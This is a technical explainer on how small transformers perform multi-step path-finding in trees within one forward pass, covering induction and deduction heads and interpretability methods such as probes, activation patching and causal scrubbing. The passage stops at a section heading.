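# How small transformers carry out multi-step symbolic reasoning inside a single forward pass

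## Many reasoning steps in a fixed number of layers

A transformer is a type of neural network, and most large language models are transformers. It passes a sequence of symbols through a fixed stack of layers and predicts the next symbol. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, which should limit how much step-by-step reasoning can go into one prediction. Small transformers still learn to solve artificial puzzles with several dependent steps in a single forward pass, without writing any step down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the calculations inside neural networks, have explained in fairly good detail how some of them do this.

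Path-finding in a tree is a good puzzle to start with. A tree consists of nodes and of arrows between them, called edges. One node, the root, has no arrow leading into it, and every other node has exactly one. Here is a small tree with root 4:

```
      4
     / \
    7   2
    |   |
    1   6
    |   |
    8   3
```

The network gets no drawing. Its input is the list of edges in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root:

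6→3, 4→7, 1→8, 2→6, 7→1, 4→2; goal 8; root 4

The correct output is the rest of the path: 7, 1, 8. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer trained on 16-node puzzles of this kind.

The first node is the difficult one because the choice at the root depends on an edge at the far end of the path. Two edges leave the root, and nothing near it favours either of them. Someone solving the puzzle by hand would probably work back from the goal: 8 hangs from 1, 1 hangs from 7, and 7 hangs from the root, so the answer is 7. Each lookup needs the result of the one before it, since they can't search for the edge into 1 until they know that 8 hangs from 1. Swapping the two bottom nodes, so that the list contains 1→3 and 6→8, leaves the top of the tree unchanged but changes the correct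 first step to 2.

### From symbols to a prediction

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is typically a word or part of a word. In the tree task, the vocabulary has 35 tokens, and a node has one token for when it is at the tail of an arrow and another for when it is at the head. Each place in the input sequence is a token position. The network first replaces the token at each position with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors in the tree network have 128 entries.

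From here on every position has its own vector, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the rule for a layer is

new vector = previous vector + attention output + MLP output

or, with *i* for the position and *ℓ* for the layer, xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it again. A vector with 128 entries also has room for several pieces of information side by side. One layer can write a node's name along some directions of the vector, another layer can write a different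 fact along other directions, and a third layer can then read one of the two without picking up the other. The mathematical name for such a set of directions is a subspace, and Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory.

The attention part moves information from one position to another. It consists of one or more attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned tables of numbers to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defines how the head uses them. To update a position, the head scores each position it may read from by multiplying the first position's query and the other's key entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which keeps the scores in a manageable range,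 and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values. When one key matches far better than all the others, its position gets nearly all the weight, and the head in effect copies that position's value.

A head can match on one thing and copy another. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into a query-key circuit, which determines where information comes from, and an output-value circuit, which determines what information moves and how the head writes it at its destination. In this field, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. The separation makes lookup possible, because a head can match on the 8 in 1→8 and bring back the 1.

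Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, a rule that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the causal mask. In the tree puzzle, this means that within an edge such as 1→8, the position of the 8 can read the 1, but the position of the 1 cannot read the 8. The goal comes after the whole edge list, so nothing the network calculates at the edge positions can depend on the goal.

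The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector (to 512 numbers in the tree network), passes each number through a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving stored facts. This division is a rule of thumb and is less clear in some circuits.

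After the last layer, the readout step multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned table, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the predicted next token. An intermediate result can therefore affect the prediction only if it reaches the final position by the end of the last layer.

### What has to happen in sequence

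Each layer updates all positions at once, so a longer edge list requires no extra layers, and a single layer could look up the parent of every node in the tree. But the heads in layer 3 compute their queries, keys and values from layer 2's output, so a result computed at one position in layer 3 isn't available to other positions until layer 4. A single position that follows a path edge by edge therefore needs a new layer for every edge.

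Six layers can cover more than six steps, because different positions can work on different stretches of the path at the same time. In the example, while the final position is finding that the parent of 8 is 1, the position of the 1 in the edge 7→1 can already be finding that the parent of 7 is 4. The final position can then copy the whole stretch from 1 up to the root at once, which saves a layer. The network has to do this advance work without access to the goal, so some of it will be on irrelevant stretches. Formal limits on what a given depth can achieve come up later, with chains of symbols.

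A chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes out as tokens and then reads back, gets around the restriction. After producing a token, a transformer adds it to the end of the input and starts another forward pass, in which the new token goes through every layer. In a standard transformer, this is the only way a result from the last layer can return to the first. A network that could write out intermediate steps could solve the tree puzzle by writing 1, then 7, then 4, with one lookup per pass. In principle, even a shallow network could follow any path that fits into its input this way. The steps would also leave a record for people to read.

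The network of Brinkmann and colleagues cannot write intermediate work before its answer, so the first token it writes after the root must be the correct child. It reads back the nodes it has written, but these only show how far along the path it is. At any later fork, the correct branch depends on the goal, as it did at the root.

### Induction heads

Most of the mechanisms in the later sections resemble a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Its main component, which they named the induction head, raises the score of B when A appears again after an earlier A followed by B. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", where the head makes "Sally" the likely next word.

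A single attention head cannot easily use an earlier "Aunt Sally" to predict "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. A query for "Aunt" matches the earlier "Aunt", so the head copies "Aunt" rather than the word after it. The query does not match "Sally" because nothing in that word itself indicates that it followed "Aunt".

In the first layer, a previous-token head at every position attends to the position just before and copies that token into the current position's residual stream. The position of "Sally" then holds both its own token and the preceding token, "Aunt", in separate subspaces. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" encodes "Aunt". Its keys come from the subspace that holds each position's preceding token, so the best match is the position of "Sally". The head's value comes from that position's own token, so it copies "Sally" to the final position, where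 the readout turns it into a higher logit for "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues tested whether such heads only reflect which words tend to follow which in ordinary text. They fed their network a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so that word statistics could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's logit.

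The two heads have to sit in different layers because the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head's output. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in a one-layer model, but they concede that this is weak evidence by itself, since one-layer models may differ from deeper ones in many ways. They therefore altered the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the key of the position before it, in a proportion learned in training. This provides the information that normally has to come from a previous-token head. With the change, one-layer models got markedly better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models did not, and two-layer models improved sooner in training than they otherwise would. The ordinary one-layer models seem to have lacked the extra sequential step.

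Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different construction in GPT-2. In this construction, the first head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies its position number, and the second head adds one to that number and attends to the resulting position. It is hard to tell from a network's behaviour alone which of the two algorithms it has learned.

The tree puzzle needs the same circuit in reverse. Brinkmann and colleagues found attention heads, which they call deduction heads, that take the node an arrow points to and return the node it comes from, so that 8 leads to 1. The first layer does the preparatory copying once, and each later layer can then perform another lookup, which lets their network climb one edge per layer.

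### The case for small networks and artificial tasks

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers of two layers or fewer, compared with 96 in GPT-3, because they hoped to find simple patterns that would recur in larger models. Studies of multi-step reasoning have another reason to start small. When a language model answers a question that seems to need three steps, the full answer may have been in its training data, and this is hard to rule out.

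Memorisation is easier to rule out with an artificial task. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer on 150,000 randomly generated trees. Their formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees with 16 labelled nodes. It counts trees that differ only in the left-to-right order of their branches as different, so the number of distinct trees is smaller, but still far larger than the training set. The network found the complete correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not been trained on, which memorised answers cannot explain.

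A program can also generate as many examples as an experiment needs, including matched pairs that differ in a single edge. The researchers know in advance what a correct solution looks like, because a tree contains only one path from the root to the goal. They can therefore list the intermediate results that each candidate algorithm would produce and search the network for them. This search is manageable because the tree network is small, with six attention heads and 1.2 million adjustable numbers. It took less than a day to train on one graphics processor. A small setting sometimes allows proofs as well. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a minimal task and a modified transformer to prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. They also found that the time until an induction head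 appears grows with the square of the input length.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to large models. Brinkmann and colleagues say they do not know whether language models would solve the tree task in a similar way, and they point out that their tokens, unlike those of ordinary text, distinguish the two ends of every arrow. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Larger models also have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that these may form other combinations that a small model has no capacity for.

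Induction heads are an encouraging precedent. Olsson and colleagues saw them appear abruptly, early in training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, just as in small ones. They did not try removing the heads from models of that size, so their evidence there was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on pretrained language models. With the output of every induction head set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But an induction head performs a single lookup, and it helps predict repeated text of every kind. Language models need to find paths in a shuffled edge list far less often, so there is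 less reason to expect ordinary training to produce the same circuit for that task.

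## How a proposed mechanism is tested

A transformer that solves the tree puzzle may be working back from the goal, or it may be following both branches down from the root until one reaches 8. Both methods give the same answers, so researchers have to examine the transformer's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to the answer. Some tests only read the activations, which can show that a piece of information is present at a certain place. Others change the activations and measure the effect on the output, which can show that the network uses that information.

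### Reading the activations

Attention weights are the easiest to inspect because they show directly which positions a head read from. If a head at the final position puts nearly all its weight on the 8 in 1→8, it is probably looking up the edge that leads to the goal. But the weights don't show what the head copied from that position, or whether any later layer used it. Barez and colleagues cite earlier research in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

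A linear probe tests whether a network's internal vectors contain a particular piece of information. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs and store the vector *h* at a chosen layer and position. They label each vector with the quantity they are looking for, such as the goal's parent, and train a linear classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to predict the label. If the classifier is accurate on new inputs, the vector contains the information in a form that one matrix multiplication can extract. The network may not use that information, however, because a vector can hold leftovers from earlier steps. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is missing, since the network could store it in a nonlinear form.

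A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it could only do by memorising them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective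 on the second.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this control. It reports that a method that had looked highly selective by other measures still reached 74.48% on random labels. One difficulty is that each random label depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word already contains what the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces the comparison with a measure of how easily a probe can extract a property, based on both the probe's accuracy and its complexity.

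In multi-step tasks, the easiest shortcut for a probe is often position in the sequence, and recent controls test for it. In one task from *Refit the Probe* (2026), a network tracks successive rearrangements of three items. A probe on a transformer read the current arrangement with 93.8% accuracy. When the researchers swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, accuracy fell to about 17.7%, which is what a probe could achieve from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, so they detected more than a state's position in the chain.

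The logit lens applies the network's own readout table to the vector after an intermediate layer, without training a probe. This gives the scores the network would produce if it stopped there. In the tree puzzle, a researcher might see 1 score highest after one layer and 7 after the next, which would suggest a climb from the goal. Not seeing such a sequence would be only weak evidence against a climb, because intermediate layers can store a node in a format that the readout table does not fit.

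The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer, *W*ᵤ(*W*ₗ*h* + *b*ₗ), where *W*ᵤ is the readout table. Its training pulls every layer's readout towards the network's final prediction, which is a drawback for studying intermediate steps. According to Barez and colleagues, it skips such steps more than the plain logit lens does. They also describe a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes to an intermediate vector affect the final layer, averaged over many inputs. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readouts were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. All three lenses show what information someone can decode from a vector, but not whether the network relies on that information.

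### Removing information

Attention knockout is a simple causal test. It sets selected attention weights to zero, so that a head can no longer read from a particular position, and lets the rest of the forward pass run as usual. If the network then gets the answer wrong, it probably needed information the head read from that position, but the test does not show what that information was.

Researchers can also delete a component's whole output by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Redwood Research's post *Causal Scrubbing* argues that both replacements can push a network outside its normal range. A later layer may then fail because it receives an unusual vector, even if it doesn't depend on the deleted information. The post recommends inserting the same component's output from another, randomly chosen input, which gives later layers a typical vector that is unrelated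 to the current question.

A component can matter even if its removal has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that large language models contain backup components, which are normally inactive but become active when another is removed.

Amnesic probing applies removal to the output of a probe. If a probe reads a yes-or-no property along the direction *w*, the method subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

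*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

A drop in performance is evidence that the network was using the property, provided the subtraction did not damage anything else. If performance does not drop, the network may have a second copy of the property in another direction. *Refit the Probe* therefore rejects removing a single direction as a test of whether the network needs the property. An older variant of the test fits a new probe after each removal and continues until no linear probe can find the property.

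### Activation patching

Activation patching moves information from one run into another. The example tree can serve as the clean input, for which the first step is 7. Swapping the two bottom nodes gives a corrupted input, for which the first step is 2. The researcher stores a component's activation from the clean run, runs the network on the corrupted input and inserts the stored activation. Brinkmann and colleagues measure the effect with the logit difference

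LD(*r*, *r*′) = Logit(*r*) − Logit(*r*′)

where *r* is the clean answer, here 7, and *r*′ the corrupted one, here 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LD is +6 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and +3 after the patch. The patch has then covered 9 of the 12 points between the two runs, or 75%. This percentage can exceed 100 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ.

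A large effect shows that the component carries information that matters for the choice between 7 and 2, but not what that information is. The component might hold the goal's parent, which is 1 in the clean tree and 6 in the corrupted one, with later layers working out the rest, or it might hold the finished answer. Either would shift the output towards 7. Path patching narrows the possibilities a little by replacing the activation only along one connection between two components.

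Researchers test whether a whole circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour degrades when they disable the circuit, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted run. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size.

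### Patching a single direction

Since one vector can hold several pieces of information, researchers often want to patch just one subspace of it. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the patched activation is

*h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B) *v*

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the amounts of each activation that lie along *v*. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output through a pathway that the network never normally uses.

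Their toy example has three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals *x*. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching the direction halfway between the first two neurons from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The network therefore appears to store *x* in this direction, even though the direction excludes the only neuron that contributes to the output on normal inputs.

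Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They propose splitting the direction into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a part that changes its output, then patching only the second part. If the effect of patching mostly disappears, the original result was misleading.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this check also rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third neuron, which is obviously the correct choice. Patching only the part of that direction that the output weights read gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check flags the correct direction too. But the result is 1.8 only if that part is left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again, and the check then flags neither the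 correct direction nor the misleading one. The toy network therefore provides little evidence about whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The patches there produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the problems, and Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching. They consider it less prone to the problem in the residual stream than inside MLP layers, and they want independent evidence that the rest of the network writes to and reads from the patched direction.

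### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which components hold which intermediate results and which components are irrelevant. If a head holds the goal's parent and nothing else that matters, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees in which the goal has the same parent. The researcher makes such replacements at random, all the way back to the input, and gives the supposedly irrelevant components activations from arbitrary inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, performance should stay almost unchanged.

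Brinkmann and colleagues express the result as a share of the original performance:

score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct token. L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss of a network that gives all tokens the same probability. With 35 possible tokens, L_random = ln 35 = 3.56. With invented values of 0.02 for L_model and 0.10 for L_scrubbed, the score would be (0.10 − 3.56) / (0.02 − 3.56), or about 0.98.

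The loss in this example has grown fivefold, even though the score is 0.98. The score stays high because the random baseline is so poor that even a crude strategy scores well. A network that only narrowed the first step to the root's two children, and gave each a probability of one half, would have a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 and a score of 0.81. A score between 0.8 and 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis explains how a network picks the correct branch.

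Errors can also cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tried the method on artificial graphs whose true mechanism was known. The method identified true hypotheses but also accepted some false ones, because the replacements improved the result on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Reporting the loss separately for different kinds of input would reveal the cancellation. The danger is smaller in a network that is almost always right, because loss cannot fall below zero. With an L_model of 0.02, improvements can offset at most 0.02 of average damage.

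Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The method checks whether a component treats inputs as equivalent when they are equivalent under the hypothesis, and two different procedures can group inputs in the same way. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* concludes that the method cannot distinguish hypotheses with identical input-output behaviour, such as two sorting algorithms. One reader replied in a comment that it can, as long as the hypothesis breaks the algorithm into separate steps. A network that used mergesort would then fail the test for quicksort. Coarse hypotheses pass more easily, so a high score is stronger evidence when the hypothesis specifies many intermediate results.

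### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a more complicated system. Researchers specify the algorithm's intermediate variables and match each one to a part of the network. They then replace a variable's value in the algorithm with its value from a second input, do the same to the matching activations in the network, and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

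This can settle the question that ordinary patching left open above. Suppose the researcher believes that a head holds the goal's parent. The first input is the example tree, where the path is 4, 7, 1, 8 and the other branch runs 4, 2, 6, 3. In the second input, the path is 4, 1, 6, 8, so the goal's parent is 6. If the researcher is right, inserting the head's output from the second input into the first should make the network continue upwards from 6 in the first tree and output 2 as the first step. If the head held the finished answer instead, the network would output 1, the correct first step in the second tree. If the insertion had no effect, the network would still output 7. An output of 2 is therefore hard to explain unless the network continues from the inserted node.

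Wu and colleagues write that an algorithm with 100% accuracy faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. Perfect accuracy is uncommon in practice. They cite about 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even with inputs unlike those used to find the match.

The main practical weakness is that someone has to propose the algorithm first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong matches between variables and activations can miss real structure. Distributed alignment search automates only the matching, using training to find the directions that best fit a given algorithm's variables. The search must not be too flexible. Barez and colleagues report a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match an algorithm to any network, even one with random weights.

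Geiger (2025) treats activation patching, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as special cases of causal abstraction. They differ mainly in how much of the algorithm the researcher specifies in advance. Some later studies use other checks, such as rebuilding a computation graph from a single input or testing an explanation against a set of axioms.

### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may fit even a perfect result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit and run each one on its own.

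Researchers found 85 different circuits that reproduced XOR without error. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

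The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

It is unclear how far this applies to the tree network. XOR has only four distinct inputs, and each intermediate result in these explanations is either 0 or 1, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. In a 16-node tree, an intermediate result can be any of 16 nodes, and there are far more inputs to test. Méloux and colleagues also counted the explanations that passed each test separately, and fewer might pass several tests together. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue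 that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Uniqueness matters more when a study claims to have found the algorithm a network learned. Finding a different algorithm that also passes every test would undermine that claim, but it would remain mostly intact if a second circuit ran the same algorithm elsewhere in the network.

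### Standards for circuit claims

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found similar problems in the choices researchers make during an analysis. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would reach the same conclusion if they chose different but defensible settings. He fixed the design in advance and took every setting from a published implementation. The resulting circuits had a median overlap of 4%. He also converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. After he standardised the evaluation metric, which was the most influential choice, the statements still changed in 59.4% of comparisons. The rate fell to 27.1% when he held circuit size fixed and left it out of the statements.

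Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for judging interpretability claims: whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is across random seeds and settings, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the task, and whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model will do. They admit that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about small circuits and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives evidence for each item. *Position* (2026), which audits ten well-known interpretability papers, recommends that researchers state the assumptions under which their experiments support a causal conclusion.

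## Path-finding in a tree: one edge per layer

The study of the tree network grew out of a hackathon. Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to find the shortest path between two nodes and noticed that the attention heads seemed to work backwards from the goal. They had no explanation for the last two layers. Brinkmann and colleagues, including Sheshadri and Levoso, then focused on trees and tested the idea more thoroughly.

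### The task and the network

Each tree has 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. Brinkmann and colleagues sampled the trees uniformly at random and chose a random leaf (a node without children) as the goal. Every prompt lists the 15 edges first, each as a source token (the node the arrow leaves), a target token (the node the arrow points to) and a separator. The goal, a colon and the root follow, so every prompt has 48 tokens and the goal is always the 46th.

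Having separate tokens for a node as source and as target makes the puzzle a little easier, because a head can match the edge into node 3 without also matching the edges that leave it.

The network has six layers with one attention head each, and it solves 99.7% of new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the edges so that their order would not reveal the path. The task is hard mainly at forks, because at a node with only one child the next step takes a single lookup in the edge list.

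### Layer 1 prepares the lookups

The edge 3→4 starts as two vectors, one containing only the source 3 and the other only the target 4. The head in layer 1 copies the source into the target's position, which then holds both ends of the edge. It does this for all 15 edges at once, and it also copies the goal into the final position, where the root is.

To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes, using 8,000 examples for training and 8,000 for testing. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects. A perfect probe scores 1.

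| Position | What the probe predicts | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of an edge | The whole edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Target of an edge | The whole edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Path position (the root and any nodes written after it) | The goal | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Only attention moves information between positions, so the two jumps to 1.00 must come from layer 1's head. The score at the source positions stays low because the target comes later in the input, where the source positions cannot attend to it.

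The head's weights show how it finds the right position. The network's initial vector at each position combines a token vector with a position vector. Brinkmann and colleagues calculated the part of the attention score that depends on position alone:

*M* = *W*ₚ *W*_QK *W*ₚᵀ

Here *W*ₚ contains one vector per position, *W*_QK combines the head's query and key tables, and each entry of *M* is the score for one position's attention to another. The scores are highest where a target attends to the source immediately before it. Every position from the goal onwards attends to the goal. The head can therefore find the goal by its position, which works only because all prompts have the same length up to that point.

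The probes and weights don't show that the network relies on the copied goal, but a patching experiment from the hackathon gives causal evidence that it does. Sheshadri and colleagues patched an earlier network with the same number of layers and heads, using pairs of inputs with the same tree but different goals. Patching the goal's own position had a large effect before layer 1 and hardly any after it, as expected if the path positions already have their own copy by then.

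### Deduction heads

From layer 2 onwards, the network can climb the tree using deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the final position has just received, finds the edge that ends in this node, and copies the edge's source to the final position. Brinkmann and colleagues chose the name because these heads resemble induction heads, which match a token and copy the one after it, except that deduction heads copy the one before it.

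In symbols, let edge *j* run from *a*ⱼ to *b*ⱼ, and let *c* be the node whose parent the head needs. The head's output is approximately

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · value(*a*ⱼ), with *w*ⱼ proportional to exp(score(*c*, *b*ⱼ))

Only one edge leads into *c*, so only one *b*ⱼ matches. If the match is sharp, nearly all the weight goes to that edge and the output is the parent of *c*. A downward lookup would match two edges at a fork, and the head would return a mixture of both children.

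Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, analyse an idealised version of this lookup. Their transformer has one layer, and its input already combines the two ends of each edge in one vector. They construct a weight matrix that gives a node a score of α with itself and 0 with any other node. Among *n* positions, the matching one then receives a weight of

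*e*^α / (*e*^α + *n* − 1)

For a 16-node tree, *n* is 17 at the first step (15 edges, the root and the goal), so the weight is 0.90 for α = 5 and 0.999 for α = 10. The lookup becomes exact as α grows. Yang and colleagues also prove that training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps to reduce error, leads to this solution in their setting.

Brinkmann and colleagues examined the real network's layer 2 weights in a similar way. They took the nodes as layer 1's head writes them, added the effect of layer 1's MLP, and measured how well each one matches the network's original token vectors. The result supports their description that, at the path positions, the layer 2 head attends to the target that matches the goal. They consider the same analysis intractable in later layers, where the query depends on results that have passed through several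 MLPs.

They seem to be wrong to attribute deduction heads to K-composition, in which a head's keys come from an earlier head's output. The usual induction head works that way, but in a deduction head as they describe it, the earlier head supplies the value (the copied source) and the key comes from the target's own token. By their definitions this is V-composition, though the algorithm is the same under either name.

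### A worked example

A smaller tree shows the whole procedure. Node 1 is the root, and the goal is 4:

3→4, 2→3, 1→5, 1→2; goal 4; root 1

The correct output is 2, 3, 4. At the root, the network has to choose between 2 and 5. Its final position is the position of the root, and the head in each layer adds one node to it:

| Layer | Node to look up | Matching edge | Node copied to the final position |
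|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 4 (the goal) |
| 2 | 4 | 3→4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2→3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1→2 | 1 |

After layer 4, the climb has reached node 1, where the path starts. The previous node in the climb was 2, so 2 is the correct first step. The climb never reaches node 5 because it is not an ancestor of the goal.

The network also has to detect when the climb has reached the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report that it does, since the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head when the root is only four edges above the goal. How the network detects this is less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that the MLPs compare each new node with the current one. Their attention patterns were consistent with this, as path positions near the goal began to attend to themselves once the climb had reached them, but they did not test the idea further.

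After writing 2, the network starts another forward pass with 2 at the final position. The attention patterns show that every path position starts again from the goal rather than continuing the earlier search. The new position looks up 3 and then 2, which matches its own node, so it outputs 3. At the position of the 3, the network needs only one lookup to output 4.

A single training path therefore contains predictions that range in difficulty from one lookup near the goal to the full climb at the root. This range may be what allows the network to learn the procedure. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a six-layer model on the same kind of tree and suggest that the written path acts as a curriculum, with easy cases preparing the model for hard ones. Without this intermediate supervision, their models failed to learn the task unless the training data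 contained statistical biases they could exploit.

### Why the climb stops after five edges

Let *p*(*v*) be the parent of node *v*, and *p*ᵏ(*v*) the node *k* edges above it. Layer 1 writes the goal *g* into the final position, and each later layer replaces the node to look up with its parent. Layer *ℓ* therefore writes

*p*^(*ℓ*−1)(*g*)

In a network with *L* layers, the last node the lookup reaches is *L* − 1 edges above the goal, or five edges for six layers. Layer 1 can't take a step because the target positions don't yet hold their sources. An ordinary program would repeat the same lookup in a loop for as long as necessary, but the transformer has separate weights in every layer, so training had to produce the lookup five times, once for each layer after the first.

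One of the example trees that Brinkmann and colleagues published shows the problem. Its root is 12, its goal is 15, and the path between them has ten edges:

12, 10, 0, 8, 1, 5, 11, 7, 4, 13, 15

Five lookups from 15 lead to 13, 4, 7, 11 and 5. Node 5 is still five edges below the root, and the nodes found so far don't indicate which of the root's two children, 10 or 14, is on the path. A path of six edges would be a borderline case, because the fifth lookup would return the correct child of the root, but the climb would need one more step to establish that this node is a child of the root.

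The limit applies to a climb at one position in one forward pass. Yang and colleagues show that a transformer with one layer and one head can write out the path from the goal back to the root, however long it is, by doing one lookup per forward pass. To then write the path in the forward direction as well, it needs a second head. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks the stage and switches direction when the written path reaches the root.

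### Testing the climb

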